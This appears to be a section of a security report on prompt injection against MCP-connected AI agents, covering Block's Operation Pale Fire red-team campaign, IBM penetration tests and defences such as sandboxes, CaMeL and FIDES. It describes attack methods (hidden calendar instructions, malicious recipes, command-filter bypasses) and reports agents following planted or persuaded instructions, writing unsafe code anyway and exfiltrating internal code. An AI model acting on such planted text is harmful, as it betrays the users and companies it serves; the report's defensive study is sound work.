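A scanner that examines the server itself can supply other parts of the record. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) introduces one called mcp-sec-audit. Its static part searches Python code and tool descriptions for patterns that indicate abilities such as running commands or writing files. Its dynamic part starts the server in an isolated container, sends it malicious arguments and records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. The scanner then calculates a weighted risk score out of 100.

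| Test | Static part | Dynamic part |
|---|---|---|
| 491 samples from the MCPTox collection of poisoned tools | 367 detected (74.7%) | Not reported |
| Two deliberately vulnerable Python servers | Both detected | Both detected |
| Seven deliberately vulnerable JavaScript servers | None detected | All detected |

The paper also claims a detection rate of 100% on MCPTox, but this excludes 124 samples that had no explicit indicators of the kind the scanner looks for. Although MCPTox consists of attacks, the scanner rated 92.3% of the results as low risk and none as high, so a company that reviewed only high-risk tools would have reviewed none of them.

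Running the servers found more than reading their code, mainly because the static part can't yet read JavaScript. But all nine servers in that comparison were vulnerable by design, so the test provides no false-alarm rate, and a scanner that flagged every server would also have scored nine out of nine. Five of the seven JavaScript servers got exactly the same score, 60.7, even though their faults were as different as outdated packages and a misleading name. This suggests that the score partly reflects something the servers share, perhaps the way they start up.

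The scanner helps with the survey's second, third and fourth facts. For example, the sandbox records can prove that a supposed weather server can run commands. The surveyor still has to judge whether a server has more privileges than it needs, because a backup tool has to write files and a weather tool doesn't. Huang and colleagues warn that pattern matching can flag harmless code and miss disguised calls.

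It can't supply the first fact. The lab's Wikipedia server got the lowest dynamic score of the nine, 34.2, although anyone can edit Wikipedia. The problem is worse for a calendar, because the same server can be open to strangers at one company and closed to them at another. This depends on a setting in the calendar software, which can't be seen in the server's code or in how the server behaves in a sandbox with no real calendar attached.

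### An invented survey of 40 servers

Suppose that a company finishes its survey and finds 40 MCP servers. Of these, 14 can bring in untrusted text, 18 read private data and 6 are exits. The groups overlap, so a mail server may be in all three. The number of ways to choose one server for each role is

$$14 \times 18 \times 6 = 1{,}512$$

The security team has time to fix four servers. It can close four exits, for example by switching off tools that post publicly, or it can remove four entry points:

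$$14 \times 18 \times 2 = 504 \qquad\qquad 10 \times 18 \times 6 = 1{,}080$$

Closing exits eliminates two-thirds of the combinations, while removing entry points eliminates less than a third. Each exit is part of 252 combinations, compared with 108 for each entry point, because there are fewer exits.

A company could easily draw too much from this. The 1,512 combinations assume that every agent can load all 40 servers. If the company divides the servers between two groups of agents that share nothing, and each group gets half of every role, the total is

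$$2 \times (7 \times 9 \times 3) = 378$$

That is fewer than the 504 that remain after closing four exits, and the company hasn't removed any servers. But if hardly any agents loaded those four exits, closing them lowers the total while leaving most employees' agents with exactly the combinations they had before. The two remaining exits might be email and the web browser, which nearly everyone uses.

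The calculation also treats the roles as separate. If the four entry points that the team removes also read private data, the number of private sources falls to 14 and the total to 840. A mail server that fills all three roles counts as one combination when it acts alone, but it may be the most dangerous server in the company because an attacker needs no other server to be connected.

Every combination counts the same, whether it joins a public ticket form to the salary database or an employees-only wiki to the lunch menu. The count leaves out how often agents read each source, how easily an outsider can write there, whether a person approves outgoing messages and how well the model resists planted text. It also leaves out attacks that change or delete something, and leaks through links and images in an agent's replies. It covers only the servers the survey found, and one unlisted server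 that can send data out would add 252 combinations to the original 1,512.

The count is still useful for comparing fixes within one survey, provided the team counts each kind of agent separately. The team might find that the support agent has three entry points, four private sources and one exit, which make 12 combinations. Closing the exit removes all 12, and the team can ask the support staff whether they would miss it.

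## What happened when companies attacked their own agents

Some companies have had security staff attack agents as an outsider would, a practice known as red teaming, to test whether an attack would get past their real employees, models and security software. Counting server combinations doesn't test this. Block has published an unusually full account of one such exercise, Operation Pale Fire, including what went wrong.

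### Why Block's team chose the calendar

Block red-teamed goose, an agent it had developed for its own staff and released as open-source software. ZenML's *Red Teaming an Internal AI Agent Through Prompt Injection and Social Engineering*, which summarises a talk by the team, describes an internal marketplace of MCP servers that let employees connect goose to services such as Google Drive and Jira. Goose also came with a tool for running commands on the user's computer, so an attacker needed only an entry point.

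The team chose Google Calendar from the servers that employees commonly used. Outsiders' invitations appeared on employees' main work calendars, and a sender could have Google skip the usual invitation email. Without that email, the employee got no notice and the company's mail filters had nothing to scan. The team put instructions in an event's description and hid them from anyone who opened the event. The instructions told goose to install a program that the team controlled, presented as an update to the calendar server.

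Published accounts disagree about when this happened. ZenML gives autumn 2024, but also reports that employees used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Bhardwaj's *Operation Pale Fire* gives January 2026, when Block published its post. But on 19 August 2025 goose's developers (2025) added a warning about suspicious text in shared workflow files, which closely matches one of the fixes Block describes. The operation therefore probably took place between February and August 2025. Block's post places it after goose's public release, whereas ZenML and an abstract of Block's talk at the BSidesSF conference place it before.

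### No success from about 250 invitations

The team sent its invitations at 8 a.m. for a meeting at 9 a.m. the same day, and urged employees to ask goose what was on their calendars. After about 50 invitations, the team reached Google's limit for outside senders, so it continued at 50 a day. A successful attack would have made the employee's computer request the program from the team's web server, but no computer did so in about five days.

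Block gives several reasons. Employees could choose from many models, and instructions tuned for one might fail on another, even one from the same developer. A model's output also varies randomly between runs. The rest of the context depended on which servers an employee had connected and how full their calendar was. According to ZenML, the team had written its text for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the text had little effect on employees who used Sonnet 3.7 or GPT-4. The team had tested it on calendars with two or three events, while an employee's calendar typically had eight to ten.

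The calendar server also received a major update during the campaign. Block found that the new version often fetched the wrong dates and missed the planted event, so the agent never read the instructions in it. ZenML reports instead that the update added so much text to the context that the model became less likely to make another tool call, which would mean the agent read the instructions but didn't act on them. Both may be true. Either way, the update protected employees by accident, and another update could have removed that protection.

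Zero successes in some 250 invitations therefore doesn't measure how readily the models obeyed. An employee had to ask goose about the right day, and the server had to return the event, before a model could obey or ignore it. Nobody knows how often that happened. Suppose that agents read the event $n$ times and obeyed each time with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no success is $(1-p)^n$, which is at least 5% as long as

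$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Times an agent read the event | Highest rate of obedience that fits zero successes |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 0 | 100% |

The models resisted very well if agents read all 250 invitations, but they could have followed the planted instructions more than half the time if agents read only three. Block could have narrowed this range by counting the goose session records that contained the planted event, but it reports no such count.

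### Recipes and a false bug report

The team next tried recipes, which package goose's extensions, prompts and settings so that employees can share a workflow. An employee could load a recipe by clicking a link, and at the time goose showed little of what was inside. Goose then added the recipe's text to the system prompt, which normally holds the operator's instructions. Models are trained to give those instructions the highest priority, so a model would be more likely to follow malicious instructions in a recipe than in a calendar note.

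The new invitations linked to such a recipe and to a video meeting. ZenML reports that employees joined the first meeting and the team was unprepared. For a later one, the team made slides, ran the meeting like an internal training session and walked attendees through running the recipe. Little in Google Meet showed them that the host was an outsider. Requests reached the team's server, but a typo kept the program from running. Nobody had noticed the typo in testing because goose had corrected it.

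For the third campaign, the team contacted goose's developers through public channels and reported a fake bug in the way recipes handled Arabic text. One team member knew enough about right-to-left text to make the report convincing. An employee ran the recipe while investigating the bug, and this time the program ran too. It imitated a common infostealer, malware that collects passwords and other data from a computer. Block's monitoring flagged the activity. The company's response team isolated the affected system, then worked with the attackers to reconstruct what had happened.

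ZenML says in its opening summary that both the calendar and the recipes led to code running on employees' laptops, but in its detailed account it agrees with Block that the calendar campaign failed. The calendar was an entry point throughout, but no attack through it worked on an employee. The attack that worked used a file that a stranger had persuaded someone to run, and a survey limited to MCP servers would have missed it.

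The detection is good news, but the team had modelled its program on malware that Block's threat intelligence staff were already seeing elsewhere, partly to test whether the existing alarms worked. An attacker who stole documents through the agent's ordinary tools would leave much less for those alarms to detect.

### A Google Docs server that could share files outside

Block's team also audited the servers in the internal marketplace for ways to send data out, according to ZenML. It found a Google Docs server that let goose share documents with people outside the company. Block's post doesn't mention the audit, and ZenML doesn't say how many servers the team checked or what Block did about the Google Docs server.

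The survey before the first campaign covered ways for attacks to get in, whereas the audit covered ways data could get out. A filter that blocks unknown websites would not prevent a leak through a shared file, because the file never leaves Google's service.

Testers from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, used a similar exfiltration route against an unnamed organisation's internal assistant. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that they convinced the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for their own GitHub repository. GitHub was an approved site, so the assistant could copy sensitive internal code there. Because the testers persuaded the assistant directly, the case shows that code could leave by this route, but not that text planted in a ticket would have worked as well.

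### What Block changed

The first three changes below come from Block's post. Block also mentions new detection of prompt injection. ZenML is the source for the checks and limits on commands.

| Change | What it does | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar shows only events from known senders until the employee responds | Keeps strangers' unannounced events off the calendar | Known senders, and agents that also read mail |
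| A recipe's instructions are visible when it loads | Lets the user see what the recipe asks for | The user has to read and understand them |
| goose removes hidden text from recipes | Gives the user and the model the same text | Harmful instructions in plain view |
| Detectors for prompt injection and dangerous commands | Flag suspicious activity for a closer look | Unfamiliar attacks and false alarms |
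| Limits on which commands goose can run | Leaves planted text fewer ways to do damage | Permitted commands with unexpected abilities |

The first detector proposed for goose searched for known patterns, and developers later added optional detection by a machine-learning model. The detector examines tool calls before they run and asks the user about risky ones. The documentation for goose calls these checks "a safeguard, not a guarantee". Its *Prompt Injection Detection* confusingly describes a higher threshold as stricter. The documentation also says the agent pauses only for threats that score above the threshold, so a higher one should produce fewer warnings. A company would do well to test the setting before relying on it.

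Block's team tried open-source detectors, but they raised too many false alarms. It had better results with its own classifier, followed by a language model for a closer check. ZenML reports no error rates, and the speaker admitted still struggling to balance missed attacks against false alarms. In a later exercise with the defenders, the team found that hidden text left unusual traces in the logs, which gives staff something more specific to search for than suspicious English.

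OSV's *CVE-2026-85623* (2026) describes another flaw in recipes. In goose 1.37.0, a recipe could run commands through the settings that start a local MCP server, because the recipe scan didn't inspect those settings. The commands could run without the model following any instructions. The warning that goose introduced for new recipes covers only the title, description and instructions, so even a careful reader might not have seen the commands.

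### Two penetration tests of proprietary agents

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025. They don't say which products they tested or whether these were IBM's own. The team wanted to know whether proprietary agents, which go through stricter reviews, avoid the weaknesses researchers keep finding in open-source ones.

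The first product helped developers fix bugs on GitHub. When a developer tagged an issue, one group of agents read the issue and its comments, searched a copy of the code and proposed a fix. A second group could then write the change for a developer to approve. The testers had the product's source code and an isolated copy of the product to attack. The testers think an outsider could have learned much the same without the source code, by experimenting. This was easy to do because the product was open to the public and gave detailed feedback on failed attacks, so an attacker could practise on a private project first.

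Anyone who could open an issue could mislead the assistant. If the error message in an issue didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. A false report could get it to alter its own copy of the code to match the error message and then propose a fix based on the altered copy.

An issue could also make the assistant run commands. Its developers allowed only certain commands and banned some of their options, but a few of the permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs. The filter also didn't check the banned list once a command matched the permitted list. Eykholt and colleagues used these gaps to take control of the container, the supposedly isolated environment where the assistant ran. From there they could reach stored copies of other customers' code. The existing monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted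 internal service.

The development team had treated the tag as the safeguard, reasoning that a user who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". However, planted text could be invisible on the page the user reviewed and still reach the agent. Showing users exactly the text that the agent receives would fix that problem, but they would still be consenting before the agent had chosen any action. Reviewing the proposed code afterwards couldn't protect the container, where the commands had already run.

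Pattern matching failed for a different reason. The developers had built their list of permitted commands from those that agents often used in benchmark tests, but such a list is unsafe if any command on it can be used to do harm. Block's limits on goose could have the same weakness, depending on which commands they permit.

The second product let users build chatbots and give them tools, including tools that ran the user's own Python code. The attacker in this test was a user of the platform, so the attack did not use planted text. When the testers asked for code that would give them control of the container, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also ran users' code without involving a model. The container allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and still held files from earlier sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's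 data.

| | Operation Pale Fire | GitHub assistant | Chatbot platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider | Anyone who can open an issue, or a project's owner | A user of the platform |
| Target | Employees at work | An isolated copy of the product | The platform's containers |
| Way in | Calendar events, then recipes | Text in issues, or files in a project | Requests to the model, or code run directly |
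| Result | One compromised laptop | Misleading fixes and control of the container | Control of the container |
| Existing monitoring | Detected the final attack | Raised no alarm | No result reported |

Only the GitHub assistant was successfully attacked through text an outsider had left for an agent to read. Eykholt and colleagues don't mention MCP, but the GitHub issue reached the assistant's context much as it would through an MCP server. They give no success rates. The models were open-source ones from 2025, and a newer model might ignore the same issues, but the faults in the command filter and the container would remain until someone fixed them.

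To see whether security had improved since 2025, the researchers examined the code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. OpenClaw had more layers of protection than the products they had tested, including sandboxes for tools. But its main session ran outside a sandbox by default, and its permission rules were so complicated that users could easily weaken them by mistake.

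### What so few cases can support

Companies decide which of their tests to publish. Block described its operation after making repairs, and nobody outside IBM Research can check the results for two unnamed products. Other companies may stay quiet because their tests found nothing or because they found a disaster. These cases therefore can't show how many company agents an outsider could hijack, but they do show that particular attacks worked on real products. Other products probably have similarly weak filters and containers.

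Companies seldom publish their failures, so Block's may be the most useful part of its account. The team said it should have built an automated way to test its attack text across models and versions of goose. Some attacks that worked in testing failed the next day because a model had changed, so the team also recommends testing and attacking on the same day. A company repeating the exercise should use realistically full calendars and record separately how many invitations arrived, how many an agent read and how many it obeyed.

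## Limits on what an agent can do after reading untrusted text

Even a well-trained model will follow some planted instructions. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A company can therefore plan for an agent that has already followed an attacker's instructions, and limit the damage it can do. Most of the controls are settings or ordinary programs outside the model, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

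Suppose a support worker asks an agent to "summarise this ticket and email the customer". The ticket contains a planted instruction to send the company's customer list to another address, and the model tries to carry it out.

### Permissions

An agent can leak only the data it can read. If a support worker can look up 10,000 customers but the agent's token covers only the customer who opened the ticket, a planted instruction can expose just one record. The ticketing service enforces the token's limits, so they hold regardless of what the model outputs.

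Separate tools for reading and writing let a company give an agent less access. If a single tool reads, comments on and deletes tickets, the company has to allow all three actions or none, but if each action has its own tool, it can switch off commenting and deleting. It should also remove the matching rights from the token, because an agent with a command line might find the token and use it without going through the server's tools. Anthropic says that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than an agent that can change live systems.

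A server can reach the company's software through a shared service account or as the user who made the request. With a shared account, an agent working for a trainee can read everything the account can read, and the ticketing system's logs may not show whose agent it was. With the user's identity, the agent can reach only what that user can, which is often still too much, as the GitHub case showed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and that security teams should verify on whose behalf an agent acts. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain and gives the agent's environment a token with reduced permissions for one session. An administrator can revoke that token without affecting the user's own credentials.

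A company can also write rules for individual tool calls. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent, which uses such rules, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Both rates are for AgentDojo's known attacks and don't measure how much legitimate work the rules blocked.

The support agent needs to read the ticket and send an email, so this customer's data can still leak even with narrow permissions. Narrow permissions also require someone to predict what each task needs, and an agent with too little access fails halfway through. MCP offered little help with managing permissions as of May 2026, when the NSA noted that MCP components could not exchange role-based permissions when connecting.

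### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

In a sandbox, the operating system or a virtual machine blocks access to outside files and networks. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent read files but write only inside the project's folder, with no network access by default. Claude Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine that can access little besides the folder the user selected. The user can make that folder read-only, or let the agent write files but not delete them.

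In Anthropic's phishing test, the instruction to send out an employee's cloud credentials came from the user, so the model had no reason to find it suspicious. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the credentials from being sent, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, so unless the company also protects the credentials file, the network block is the only safeguard.

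A company can limit an agent's network access to a list of approved addresses, but data can still leak through an approved address, as it did from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permission to use every function behind it, which for its own address included uploading files to any customer's account.

The repair, a new filter, had to run inside the virtual machine because only there could the session's own token be identified. On Anthropic's servers, an upload with the attacker's key looked like any other customer's upload. The filter also blocks request headers that would make the server fetch material from elsewhere. A company that approves GitHub or Google Drive has the same problem, since attackers can open accounts there too, and it needs a way to restrict its agents to its own accounts.

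An outgoing filter on the laptop also can't control what a remote MCP server does. The filter might allow a connection to the company's mail server, which then delivers the customer list to any address the agent supplied. The company has to restrict the recipients in the mail server or in the rules for calling it.

Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so a failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when the virtual machine was updated and sometimes needed other programs on the user's computer. As a result, the virtual machine no longer limits what a malicious or flawed local server can do.

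The virtual machine's isolation also blocks the customer's security software, which detects only a single process and can't inspect what's inside. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. The standard virtualisation software didn't fail in any of the incidents Anthropic describes, but Anthropic's custom filter did.

### Human approval

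The support worker could approve the email before it is sent. This can work well because such requests are rare enough to deserve attention and the worker knows who the customer is. If the approval dialog shows the recipient's full address and the full text, an unfamiliar address or a list of 10,000 names should stand out.

Approval works less well when the agent asks for it constantly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Most requests are harmless and users should approve them, so the 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic doesn't report how often users approve a harmful request placed among ordinary ones, which would be a better measure.

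The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do little damage. Containment can therefore make approval more useful by letting people focus on actions with consequences outside the sandbox.

Anthropic has also automated some approvals. A classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user asked. The agent takes those actions on its own initiative, so the 17% doesn't measure how many planted instructions would get through.

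Experienced users who let an agent run without approvals also interrupt it more often than new users do. They watch for the agent to go off course instead of checking each step. They can stop a bad edit this way, but an email that leaks data may be sent before anyone notices.

Approval prompts don't protect users who can't judge the request. Anthropic doesn't expect the typical Cowork user to be able to read a shell command, as a developer can, so it relies on fixed boundaries there. Approval prompts also can't stop anything that happens before they appear. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code in a downloaded project run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads the project's settings.

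### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which abilities an agent may combine. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but B includes sensitive systems and C includes any change, so it also covers attacks that do damage without leaking data. If an agent needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

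The rule leaves a developer some choice about what to give up. Meta's example is an email assistant:

| Properties kept | Restriction on the assistant | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| A and C | Has no private data or sensitive systems | Help with the user's real mailbox |
| A and B | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Unattended replies to new contacts |

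The support agent could keep A and B and let the worker approve each email.

An agent can also change configuration during a session. Meta describes one that starts by browsing the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The untrusted text is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send out what it reads. If communication were restored later, the untrusted text could cause the agent to leak private data.

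Removing A, the agent's exposure to untrusted text, is difficult. Meta's example of an internal coding agent filters its sources by author, but employees often paste text from outsiders into documents that list the employee as the author. Meta also warns that an agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes or repeat false information, and that users may approve actions without checking them. Its post contains no test results. The rule's main advantage is that developers can apply it when they design an agent, without estimating how often the model will follow an attacker's instructions.

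### Blocking exits after untrusted text

A host can apply a similar rule while the agent runs. At the start of each session, the host allows calls to exits. When a tool that can carry outsiders' text returns a result, the host marks the session as untrusted and refuses every later call to an exit. The mark stays until the user starts a new session with an empty context.

For the support worker's request, this would happen:

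1. The agent reads the ticket, and the host marks the session.
2. The model writes a summary.
3. The planted instruction leads the model to call the email tool with the customer list. The host refuses.
4. The model calls the same tool to send the summary to the customer, as the worker asked. The host refuses again.

The host tracks only whether the session contains untrusted text, so the rule would block the legitimate email even if nothing had been planted in the ticket. The agent can't send the email before reading the ticket because the email depends on what the ticket says. The worker could send the summary by hand, or the host could ask for approval instead of refusing, but that brings back the problem of tired reviewers.

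Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested roughly this rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark and blocked consequential tool calls once the context held untrusted text. Averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, the success rate without any attack fell from 84% to 42%. It fell most on Slack tasks, from 93.3% to 20.0%. It did not fall on travel tasks, because the policy still allowed many of their tools as long as no private data leaked. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether the agent's job is to read something from outside and then act on it, as a support desk agent's job usually is.

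### CaMeL: planning without reading

The host could allow the legitimate email if it knew that the decision to send it came from the worker and not from the ticket. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models for this purpose. One model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this idea. For the support request, it would work as follows:

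1. The planning model receives the worker's request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When a step requires understanding text, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model. This model returns an answer in the form that the plan specifies, such as an email address.
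4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the company's policies. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The plan might look like this invented one:

```python
ticket = read_ticket("4127")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the problem", ticket.description)
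send_email(
    to=ticket.customer_email,
    subject="Your support ticket",
    body=summary,
)
```

The planted instruction is in `ticket.description`, which only the reading model receives. That model may follow the instruction and write a useless summary, in which case the customer gets a strange email. Nothing else leaks, because the reading model can't call a tool and the plan has no line that fetches the customer list.

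*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a weakness in Willison's original design that steps 4 and 5 address. For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. If an attacker can alter the notes, the reading model may return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the user's plan but sends the document to the wrong person. CaMeL records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can block its use or require the user to confirm it.

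Someone has to write and maintain those policies, and if they are too strict, users see constant requests for approval. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and says that prompt injection isn't fully solved. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's results before it sees any. MCP lets a server publish a schema for its results, but if the server returns everything as a block of prose, the planner knows little about the structure in advance.

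CaMeL is a poor fit for a request such as "do whatever this ticket asks", because the planner can't plan steps that only the ticket contains. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers whose designs deliberately trade the ability to solve arbitrary tasks for security.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, also hides untrusted text from the planning model, but it lets the model plan one step at a time. Each piece of data has a label for who may read it and another for whether it is trusted. In a more detailed version, the second label lists everyone who could have written the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the possible readers shrink to those who may read both, and the possible writers grow to include everyone who could have written either:

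$$\text{readers: } \{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

$$\text{writers: } \{A,B,C\} \cup \{B,C,D\} = \{A,B,C,D\}$$

If the support agent summarises the ticket together with the staff's internal notes, only people allowed to read both may receive the summary. The customer may read the ticket but not the notes, so FIDES blocks the agent from emailing them the summary. It allows a summary of the ticket alone. The policy can also require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from trusted sources, while letting the body of the message depend on untrusted text.

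FIDES puts a tool result in a variable only if showing it would make the planner's context less trusted. The planner can then send the reading model a question with a limited set of answers, such as whether a ticket requests a refund. The answer may be false, but it can't carry an instruction because the choices are fixed, so a policy may let the planner see it and use it to choose the next step.

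With its checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of the AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, 8 percentage points more than simple blocking but 34 fewer than an agent with no protection. With o1, a reasoning model, Costa and colleagues report a 16% advantage over blocking. Many of the failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

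No attack succeeded against FIDES with its checks on, compared with 152 against the unprotected agent. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues excluded cases in which the policy had blocked the harmful call, permitted the action or allowed only a change to some text. Their count therefore covers only attacks that broke the policy, and an attacker might still have got a misleading sentence into a message.

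Costa and colleagues also used knowledge of the attacks to set the labels, marking a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company doesn't know in advance where attackers will write, so it would have to base its labels on a survey of who can write to the data each tool returns. If someone wrongly labeled a calendar as trusted, attacks written in it would bypass the protection.

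Labels can also miss information revealed by the agent's choices. If a plan emails the customer only when the private notes mention a refund, the customer can learn about the notes from whether an email arrives, even if it contains nothing private. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks, because that would rule out too many ordinary tasks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that using labels to track data but not the plan's choices isn't enough for every plan. It also finds that a refused call can leak data if the attacker can see its arguments, but showing only the refused tool's name is harmless.

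### Tests of these designs in 2026

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where a main agent passes work to specialised agents. They switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the results reflect only the effect of separating planning from reading. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

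CaMeL had less room to reduce attacks on the newest models than the average suggests. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A company that uses GPT-5.5 would give up some task success for no measurable gain on these attacks, but it would limit what attacks could make the planner do, including attacks that nobody has written yet. Whether that limit is worth the lost task success depends on what the agent could do if hijacked.

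The few attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, the main agent asked a second agent for information about job applicants from a database, then included a summary of it in a request to a third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed the data to an outsider, even though each agent used CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. No attack then succeeded, but task success fell by another 3.2 points on average. MCP results pass between agents in the same way when one agent serves as another's tool, so a company can't assume that a system is safe just because each agent in it is safe.

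*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner has to prepare for every screen the agent might meet, so its plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but they could influence which of its branches the agent took. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site.

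CaMeL also checks policies one call at a time, just before each call runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce a rule such as "never disconnect a computer before the response team has approved it", and it sends a plan that breaks the rule back to the planning model for repair. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

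| Defence | Test | Change in task success | Change in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking after untrusted text | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84% to 42% | 152 to 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84% to 50% | 152 to 0 |
| CaMeL without data policies | Several agents, five models | 21.6 points lower | 12.9% to 0.2%, on a different benchmark |
| CaMeL for computer use | OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks | Up to 57% of leading models' performance kept | No comparable rate |

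### The NSA's recommendations of May 2026

The NSA recommends many of the older controls to organisations that use MCP. Its recommendations cite only the MCP project's own pages, although an earlier part of the document describes real flaws and demonstrations. The assessments below also draw on the tests and incidents already described in this report.

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Filter outgoing connections | Evidence: Anthropic's phishing test and the Cowork leak, which also shows that a list of addresses isn't enough |
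| Sandbox tools and limit their access | Evidence: the calendar attack on Claude Desktop, whose extensions ran without a sandbox |
| Keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data | Evidence: the GitHub demonstration |
| Check every argument against a schema and expected values | Evidence for flaws in code, such as those in Anthropic's Git server; little for instructions in valid free text |
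| Choose maintained servers and patch them | Evidence: repaired flaws, including one in MCP-Inspector, a testing tool, that let attackers run code |
| Filter each tool's output before passing it on | Partial evidence: detectors reduce success rates, but attackers can reword their text |
| Log every call with its arguments and the identities involved | General practice |
| Sign messages and give them an expiry time | General practice |
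| Run servers locally when they handle private data | General practice |

Logging is sensible, but it mostly helps after the damage is done. Anthropic points out that when planted text makes an agent leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay.

The NSA suggests signing sensitive messages to protect against forged and repeated requests. Like AttestMCP's certificates, these signatures would not protect against the stranger's text in the support ticket.

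The advice to run servers locally needs the most care. A local server keeps private data away from an outside hosting company, but without the recommended sandbox, it might be able to read more private data than the remote server it replaced.
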